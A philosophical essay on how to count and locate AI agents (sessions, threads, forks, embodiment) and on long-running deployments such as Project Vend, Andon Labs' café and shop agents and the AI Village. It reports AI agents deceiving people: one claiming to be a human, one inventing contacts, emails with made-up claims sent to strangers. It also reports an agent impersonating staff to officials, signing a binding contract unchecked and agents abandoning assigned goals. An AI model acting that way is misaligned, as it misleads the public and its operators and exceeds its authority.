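| The model running on one server | 2 | 1 | No |
| The session alone | 3 | 1 | No |
| The session with its notes | 3, with a part in common | 1 | It continues all three |
| The character | 2 | 1 | Yes, the usual assistant |
| The whole group | 1 | 1 | Yes, if the notes hold the group together |

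Counting either the weights or the group gives one, but they are different things. The weights also serve thousands of strangers, whom the group excludes, and the group includes the notes file. If the notes are part of each session's memory, A, B and C are like three Ottos sharing one notebook, and D starts with all three as its past.

The number of characters depends on how lasting a character has to be. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reserve "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that can be recognised in other conversations. The helpful assistant qualifies, but a stingy travel agent invented for one afternoon may not. If it doesn't, there was only one persona on Monday.

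These counts could matter outside philosophy. If B notes the wrong date and D then pays for a room that nobody can use, someone has to decide whether one agent made a mistake or one agent misled another. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this question "Which AI Did It?" and argue that the law cannot hold anyone accountable until it is answered. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* considers whose welfare would be at stake if a model had any, and compares the view that every conversation has a separate subject with the view that the base model has a single one. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) sampled 948,400 sessions from two weeks on one platform, so the number of subjects can differ between the two views by a factor of many thousands.

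### Threads, selves and groves

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that people talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes the definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before, meaning that it receives the earlier instance's conversational history as its context. By this definition, there were three threads on Monday, and D doesn't continue any of them because it received their notes but not their conversations.

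Chalmers uses elimination to identify what a user is talking to. He rejects the weights because they are an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rejects the server because it handles many conversations at once and a single conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California. He also rejects what he calls the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. A provider may switch to a different model halfway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

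*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* uses an example from Chalmers to explain that a virtual entity can be real. An Amazon shopping cart keeps its contents even though different computers around the world run it at different times. Chalmers makes only a modest claim about a thread's mind. He says it has "quasi-beliefs", meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, and he grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too.

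Beckmann and Butlin think a switch of model brings in a new mind. They describe a case in which Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it". A pattern representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line, and the cache carried this plan forward while Claude wrote. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it couldn't use Claude's cache. It would have to compute its own from the text and might plan to end on "habit" instead. When the same model continues on another server, however, it recovers the "rabbit" plan almost exactly.

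The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. He considers this too little to make a lasting individual and speaks of a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache also connects the steps. In Llama 3 70B, they argue, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions).

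The figure of 64,000 links means less than it seems to, because a new server can rebuild the cache from the transcript and the weights, apart from small rounding errors. Birch could say that the links are just his thin connection written out at length. Beckmann and Butlin could answer that a mind depends on what a system uses while it runs, even if a much shorter description is enough to rebuild it. Both sides accept the same facts about the machinery, so more engineering detail probably won't settle their dispute.

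Congdon objects to Chalmers from the opposite direction. He expects that two models taking turns writing one token each would still produce coherent text, so coherence doesn't show that anything lasts from one token to the next. He adds that some models already send each token through a different subset of their weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that all tokens in such models still share the attention layers, so the links through the cache survive. They would presumably say that two alternating models involve two minds, like two people writing a story one word at a time.

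In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) describes two ways a chatbot can use "I" and thinks it is a mistake to ask which is correct. If a chatbot says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", the "I" must extend beyond the conversation, since any improvement will come in later training. If the user complains about something the chatbot said in another window, the chatbot can reasonably deny having said it, and "I" then covers only the current conversation. A self confined to one conversation would, in his words, flicker into being with each exchange and lie dormant in between, and a user could copy, edit or merge it like any other text. He offers this as a way of speaking that might ring true, not as a discovery about what the system is.

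Shanahan contrasts such systems with Samantha in the film *Her*, who knows she is holding 8,316 other conversations. Real sessions have no access to one another's memories. But Shanahan explicitly leaves out tools and memory that lasts between conversations, and a notes file supplies some of what he says is missing, because session A can read what session B found out an hour ago. The three sessions in the example are more integrated than his chatbots but much less integrated than Samantha.

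Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* compares the situation to plants. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens growing from one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so each is in a sense an individual, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. Kulveit lists a similar range of possible individuals for AI: the conversation, the model, the family of models that share a name, the character, and perhaps a loose collective of similar systems. He thinks fine-tuning could move a character to a different model, much as a gardener grafts a branch onto another tree. None of his categories quite fits sessions that leave notes for one another, and a reader commenting on the post suggests that these look more like an organisation.

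### The body as a source of "here"

Shanahan calls language models disembodied because they lack "a spatially confined body that is the locus of their perception and action". Maurice Merleau-Ponty had made the underlying point in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). A person doesn't usually have to find out where her body is. She locates everything else relative to it, such as the cup in front of her and the door behind her.

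Gareth Evans connected perceived location with action in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who hears a bird on her left already knows which way to turn, without first working out where she and the bird are on a map. Her hearing and her movement share the same "left", and Evans called space organised in this way egocentric.

John Perry showed in 1979 that no description can replace this kind of knowledge. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them about it, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he could think "I am making a mess".

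Software agents face the same problem. Suppose the notes file says that session B has reserved the wrong hotel. B can read this and leave the reservation alone, because nothing in the note identifies the reader as B. A harness can solve this by adding a line such as "You are session B", and the agent may then act correctly. But the line is only text, and if the harness gave it to A by mistake, A would have no bodily sensations or physical surroundings to reveal the error. An agent's use of "I" also doesn't show that the word refers to a single thing. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) calls the inference from the word to a single bearer "deictic laundering".

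A working directory comes close to being a "here". It is the folder a terminal uses to find a file when a command doesn't give the file's full location, so "open notes.txt" can open different files depending on where the agent is. The agent can also move to the enclosing folder or into a subfolder. But it can act on any file without going there first, by writing out the full location. It can have terminals open in five folders at once, and a hundred sessions can share a working directory without interfering with each other until two of them change the same file.

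On a desktop, the cursor marks where the agent's next click will land, while what the agent sees depends on how far the page has scrolled. Either can change without the other. But a person's eyes and hands are attached to the same trunk, so when she walks to the window, what she can see and what she can reach change together.

A network address is even less like a body. Other computers use it to send replies, and several sessions on one server may share the same address. It can still affect what an agent perceives, since a website may use it to infer a visitor's country and show different fares. But if the provider moves a session to another city and routes its requests through the old address, the page need not change.

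In Evans's terms, all three fall short because none of them organises both perception and action around one point. Some software does, such as Aggarwal and Welleck's three-dimensional scenes, where each of the agent's moves changed both the view and what lay ahead. A game with a single first-person character does the same. If "here" requires only such a point, then browsers and terminals lack a "here" because of how people designed them, and the difference is contingent. A camera position in a game would not have satisfied Merleau-Ponty, who was writing about a body that someone lives in and feels from within.

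### Two equal continuers

At noon on Monday, the harness forks session A. The copies, A1 and A2, have the same record up to that moment. A1 then reserves the 8.10 train and A2 reserves the 9.45. This allows an argument against calling A an individual agent at all:

1. A1 and A2 continue A equally well.
2. A can't be the same agent as both, because then A1 and A2 would be the same agent, and they have made different reservations.
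3. Choosing one of them would be arbitrary.
4. An individual agent can't end in this way, with nothing destroyed and two equal claims to be it.
5. So A was never an individual agent.

Step 4 is the weak one. A well-fed *E. coli* grows, copies its DNA and divides into two nearly equal cells. Enactivists regard the bacterium as a clear case of an agent even though it will have two continuers within the hour. Cutting a strawberry plant's runner likewise turns one connected plant into two, but the original was still a plant before the cut.

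The bacterium builds the second cell from its own food, and a membrane separates each new cell from the other. In the agent's case, the harness copies A from outside, and the server's software keeps A1's cache apart from A2's. An enactivist can object that A doesn't produce itself or mark itself off, as the individuality condition requires. Barandiaran and Almendros say language models fail this condition, but a session that nobody ever copied would fail it too, so the objection doesn't depend on copying.

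Derek Parfit instead concluded from imagined cases of people who divide that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as continuity of memory and intention, rather than identity. He argued that a person could have this continuity with two successors at once. Chalmers is sympathetic to the psychological view of identity, and on his definition a fork produces two threads with a common beginning.

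The second argument from copying is that a copyable agent may have little to lose. If the user deletes A2 one second after the fork, A1 still has almost everything A2 had. If she deletes it after a month of separate work, that work is lost unless the harness kept the record. A mouse's death, by contrast, is a complete loss however similar its littermates are.

Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978) bears on both location and loss. Surgeons in Houston remove the narrator's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it by radio to his body. When he stands looking at the vat, he tries to think of himself as being inside it, and can't. He seems to be wherever his eyes and hands are, even when they are later deep under Tulsa. If that is right, machinery and point of view can be in different places, so it doesn't matter that an agent's weights are in a distant data centre. The story applies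 less well to a browser agent than to a robot, because the narrator still has a body that gives him a location until the radio links fail.

Later a computer runs an exact duplicate of the brain, and a switch determines which of them controls the body. As long as their states match, the narrator notices no difference when he flips the switch. By the end they have diverged, and the one that regains control describes two horrible weeks of feeling the body move without being able to direct it. Deleting one while they matched would seem a small loss, but deleting either at the end would look like killing someone. This is only a story, and readers who doubt that a program could feel horror will judge the ending differently. Still, it suggests that the seriousness of a deletion depends on how far the copies have diverged and on whether anyone is there to suffer it, so being copyable doesn't by itself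 make the loss small. It also suggests that counting minds is different from locating them, because for a while two minds take the same place to be "here".

An octopus might seem to be the reverse, with several controllers in one animal. It has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms, and a severed arm can still pull away from a pinch. Yet we count a healthy octopus as one animal. This shows that an individual doesn't need a single central controller, which helps the case for counting A, B, C and their notes as one agent. But the arms share a blood supply and a stomach, and they all die if a seal kills the octopus, whereas the user can close session B without affecting A or C. The octopus therefore supports the embodied theorist's view that a body can bind loosely connected parts into one individual by giving them a common fate. A shared notes file does this only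 weakly.

### Running a single copy

Much of this confusion comes from how companies run their models, and an operator could avoid it by running public weights on one private computer and only ever starting one session. Counting by weights, running models, sessions or groups would then give the same answer, one. The agent would also have a single known location, on a computer that no strangers shared. So whether an agent actually has many copies depends on how it is run.

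She could still copy the files whenever she liked. Special hardware might prevent this. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed what he calls "mortal computation", in which the values a chip learns would work only on that chip and would be lost with it. But if something is stored as ordinary digital files, anyone with access to all of them can copy it exactly.

The possibility of being copied probably doesn't disqualify the agent under any of the 4E theories. A copy that nobody makes has no effect on the session in the locked room, just as the outsider's unused power to reset the field had no effect on the mouse. If someone does make a copy, the agent has two continuers, but so does a bacterium that divides, and enactivists count bacteria as agents.

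Moving a model from a browser into a robot can give it a location without making it unique. Suppose a company trains a robot in one kitchen and copies its weights and records into a second robot across town. Each robot has its own camera and arms, and so its own "here", but the first was as easy to copy as any browser agent, and the second starts up with records of a kitchen it has never been in. By contrast, a mouse running through a virtual corridor is still only one mouse, even though anyone can duplicate the software that makes up its surroundings.

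## Long-running deployed agents as test cases

An agent that books one train and stops hardly has time to lose anything or form a habit. Since 2025, though, companies and hobbyists have kept some agents running for months, with real customers, real money and their own notes from earlier weeks. These agents help test which differences between software and bodily life are contingent and which are principled. If a difference disappears when an agent runs for months in a live setting, it was contingent. If it persists in every such deployment, that is evidence that it is principled, but not proof, because a design nobody has tried might remove it.

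Survival is also weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests. Nearly all of them combine a model with fixed weights, a harness and a folder of text, so twenty failures may all have the same cause. Operators also keep repairing their agents, so an agent that does better in its sixth month than in its first may have improved because of those repairs.

### What lasts when the model stops

Suppose a user asks an agent in October to watch fares to Leeds and book a ticket when the price drops. The job may take until February, but no single run of the model lasts nearly that long. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes such an agent as one that works across many context windows and sandboxes and resumes where it left off. It resumes from whatever it or its harness has stored.

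OpenClaw, a free program that appeared in January 2026, lets people run an agent of this kind on their own computers and talk to it through ordinary messaging apps. Agentic AI's *OpenClaw* reports 373,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May, though a star means only that someone bookmarked the code. A message from the user can start the agent, and so can the heartbeat, which Mazouchi describes as a timed pulse that makes the agent check its task list. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent begins every session by reading SOUL.md, a text file about its personality and values. Another file, MEMORY.md, holds what the agent has saved from earlier sessions.

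| Stage | What carries the agent forward |
|---|---|
| Within one reply | The context and the cache on the server |
| From one call to the next | The record that the harness sends back to the model |
| When the context window fills up | A summary, or notes that the agent writes |
| Between one waking and the next | Files on a disk, and a timer or message that starts a new session |
| After a change of model | The same files, with different weights reading them |
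| After further training | The weights as well |

The last row is rare. In the deployments described below, the operators sometimes replaced the model with a newer one, but the new model hadn't learned anything from the agent's months of work. Everything the agent had learned was stored as text. Notes from Zero's *How OpenClaw Works* calls this kind of memory "A notebook, not a mind", although Clark and Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of a mind.

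*Migrating a Production Agent to GPT-5.5* (MoneyMachine, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent called Adrian that starts every 30 minutes and works for three to five, so it is inactive for 83 to 90 per cent of the day. Between runs, the model does no work for Adrian, and a separate timer program starts each run. In sleep, by contrast, a person still breathes, her brain strengthens some of the day's memories, and her ears still work, so a smoke alarm can wake her.

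Amnesia is a closer comparison, which Barandiaran and Almendros made when they likened a language model to the hero of *Memento*. But real amnesia often spares the ability to learn skills. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering his earlier attempts. By contrast, a model with fixed weights may have notes on thirty attempts at a booking form, but it will be no better at the thirty-first unless those notes contain useful advice.

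Neither comparison covers a change of model. When one OpenClaw agent used up its weekly allowance with Anthropic, the software switched it to Google's Gemini for less than a day. *Notes from the Gemini Side* (moto-westai, 2026), an essay in the agent's own voice, reports that the agent's scheduled tasks and messages continued. Its user didn't notice the change at first, but once the agent was back on Claude, he said he could tell the difference. This is a single anecdote from an unusual author, but it suggests that the files preserved the agent's duties better than its manner.

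### Shops that can lose money

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, founders of the startup Andon Labs, first had agents run a business in a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025). Its clock advances only when the agent uses a tool, so nothing happens between tool calls. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model failed to stock the vending machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and sent notice that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model protested in an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". An agent in a simulation can keep losing money after it has decided to stop, but whoever runs the simulation can restart it from the first day.

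Staying in business is weak evidence of a mind. In the simulation *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for each restocking visit. A program that followed fixed stock-control rules did better than four of the five language-model agents.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which said that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

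Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which results improved. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the operators had given Claudius newer models and better tools, including a display of what it had paid for each item, and had told it to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The employees had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts. Claudius's own experience may have contributed, but it's unclear from the results how much. People still stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with one of them before every purchase.

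Andon Labs then opened shops with larger bills. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that ran on Claude. After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. At the same average rate, the remaining $38,000 would last about two and a half months. The founders plan to continue for the full three years, so Luna may keep running even if the money runs out. The staff are protected too, because Andon Labs employs them itself and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

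According to Business Today (2026), Mona, another of the company's agents, has managed a café in Stockholm since 18 April 2026. Mona initially ran on Google's Gemini. It hired the baristas and arranged the permits, but by May it had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, having spent much of the money on setup. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* adds that it sometimes missed the bakeries' daily deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee told reporters that Mona "completely forgets" old orders once they drop out of the context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

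Some of Mona's decisions will stay in force for years after they have left its context window. Mona couldn't use BankID, Sweden's digital identification system, so it looked for suppliers that didn't ask for it. It chose an electricity supplier on that basis and signed a three-year contract without comparing prices, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*.

During the summer, Mona stopped ordering any fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that by November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and that people who came in for lunch walked out again. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that on many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much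 as the café took in.

### Agents that remember last month

The AI Village is a charity's long experiment in which a group of agents has worked every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and they share a group chat. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that the group grew from four agents to more than fifteen and cost about $10,000 a month. The operators usually set a new goal every Monday and send one to four other messages during the week. Working hours rose from two a day to four, and later to eight, according to the project's newsletter, AI Village. Even on the eight-hour schedule, the agents are inactive for 76 per cent of the week.

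After every 40 actions, the harness prompts an agent to add notes of its choice to the end of its memory. The agent then starts a fresh session that contains only its memory and the latest events. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to condense it. It keeps the condensed memory indefinitely, even when the goal changes.

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers nine months in which 19 models pursued 16 goals. With people helping in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and held an event in a park that 23 people attended. After the operators closed the chat to outsiders, one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. The agents also made serious mistakes. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed it was real for more than eight working hours. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing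 made-up claims, and dozens reached real people.

An agent's notes can change what it does later. While Gemini 2.5 Pro was setting up an online shop, it kept clicking in the wrong place and recorded the failures in its memory as software faults. It then expected the next failed click to be a fault too. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product and published a plea for help from "a Trapped AI". Its complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

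### Which differences lessened

| | Claudius | Mona | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that didn't wait | Customers' requests | Bakery deadlines | Messages from the other agents |
| Losses that stood | Goods sold below cost | Wasted food, a three-year contract | Wasted hours, emails to strangers |
| What could run out | The shop's money | The café's money, space in the context window | Working hours, space in the context window |
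| History that changed later conduct | Hard to separate from the operators' changes | Waste in summer led to an empty display in November | A record of faults led Gemini to expect more |

Two of the differences, that software environments wait for the agent and that they can be reset, don't hold for Mona. A bakery's deadline passes whether or not Mona has ordered. Real-time benchmarks had already suggested that software agents can work in environments that don't wait for them. Nobody can reset events in Stockholm either, so the contract still binds after Mona has forgotten signing it, although Andon Labs, not Mona, has to pay.

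Copying also made less difference in the Village, which normally ran one lasting instance of each model. The record of Gemini's two bad weeks therefore belonged to one agent in practice, although anyone with access to the files could have copied it.

Long deployment did less for Mona's perception. It sent the police a sketch of the café's outdoor seating without ever having seen the street. More months of running would not have shown it the street, though a camera might have. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for the café, although anyone who had worked one shift in the kitchen would have known there was no stove. It proposed using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts the egg episode from Andon Labs' blog.

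An agent with a history doesn't necessarily learn from it. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs' employees. After a warning, it promised to stop, but then did it again under another colleague's name.

### Notes that keep themselves in use

An ordinary notes file falls short of the enactivists' habit-based account because its notes don't fade with disuse. The Village's memories do fade in a way, since a note lasts only if the agent keeps it each time it rewrites its memory. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes drop from its memory the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. This looks like a habit that ended because the agent lost something that supported it.

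Suppose a note has a 0.95 probability of surviving a rewrite if the agent has acted on it since the previous rewrite, and 0.6 if it hasn't. After ten rewrites, a note in constant use would have a 60 per cent chance of remaining (0.95¹⁰), and an unused one a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰). Acting on the note would then help to preserve it, without any operator choosing this. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones from the Village's transcripts, which are available to them. They would have to allow for cases where use and survival go together without one causing the other, since an agent may use a password often and also have good reason to keep it.

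Gemini's notes about faulty software may be the best example so far of a self-sustaining habit. After a misclick, Gemini noted a software fault. The note led it to treat the next misclick as a fault too, which gave it more to record. The habit didn't help Gemini's shop, but habits can persist without benefiting whoever has them, as smoking does.

Mona's ban on fresh food may persist because of its effect on the café rather than because of Mona's notes. With no pastries on display, nobody buys one, and Mona gets no evidence that pastries would sell. Waste also stays at zero, which was the purpose of the ban. A simpler explanation is that Mona made the decision once and hasn't reconsidered it, in which case the ban has lasted without being a habit.

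An OpenClaw agent has a more direct way to shape itself. After a first conversation with its user, the agent writes its own SOUL.md, according to AI Bazaar's *IDENTITY, SOUL, MEMORY, and the other files that make OpenClaw agents unique*. It reads the file at every session and can revise it, and the file may include a rule about revisions, such as asking the user first. The file therefore guides how the agent revises it. But the first version comes from the user's answers, and the user can edit the file in any text editor. A related program, Hermes Agent, adds a self-improvement loop.

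In all these cases, the pattern might really come from the model's weights or from the people in charge. Four interventions would help determine whether it does.

| Intervention | If the pattern sustains itself through the notes | If something else holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same model empty notes | It is missing, at least at first | It appears at once, if the weights produce it |
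| Give the old notes to another model | It continues | It disappears, if it came from the first model's weights |
| Delete a few of the notes | The agent's conduct leads it to write them again | Their loss makes no difference, or an operator has to restore them |
| Stop the operators' goals and reminders | It continues | It fades, if the operators were maintaining it |

Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have come to expect faults in the same way. The Village had only one memory for each model, so we can't tell from its record. Agents from the same company tended to share failings, which is some reason to think the weights were responsible. OpenAI's agents, for example, left their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. The operators had asked for something else, so they weren't responsible for the pattern, and the agents' notes may not have been either.

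Mona is a rough example of the second intervention. Kenh14 reports that Andon Labs has moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. If the move came after the ban on fresh food, the ban stayed in force after the model that introduced it was replaced.

Project Vend shows why a pattern that keeps itself going doesn't necessarily have norms. In the second phase, Claudius had a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, and the two sometimes exchanged messages all night. One conversation drifted into "eternal transcendence", and a message in it gave the duration as 12 hours and 47 minutes. Each reply prompted the next, with no customer or employee involved. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because of the same kind of feedback, and people don't attribute norms to the howl. The conversation didn't support any other habit, and neither agent did anything to protect it. Anthropic eventually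 stopped such conversations with firmer prompts.

An enactivist can reply that running for a long time makes no difference if an agent does not produce itself. After nearly seven months, Mona had not made or repaired any part of the machinery it ran on, and its notes lasted because people kept the disks working. The reply is correct for any theory that requires an organism to make its own body, however long the agent is deployed.

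The reply is too strong when applied to the habit-based account, because habits take time to form. A run of several months could show whether a pattern would recover from damage or fade with disuse, which a five-minute run can't. The enactivist would do better to ask what an agent does when the resources that keep it running are at risk. An animal that used more energy finding food than it got from eating would starve unless it searched elsewhere or rested. Mona was in a similar position on many days, when its tokens cost at least as much as the café earned. The saving it had made was on pastries, which didn't affect whether it kept running, because Andon Labs was presumably paying for the tokens either way.
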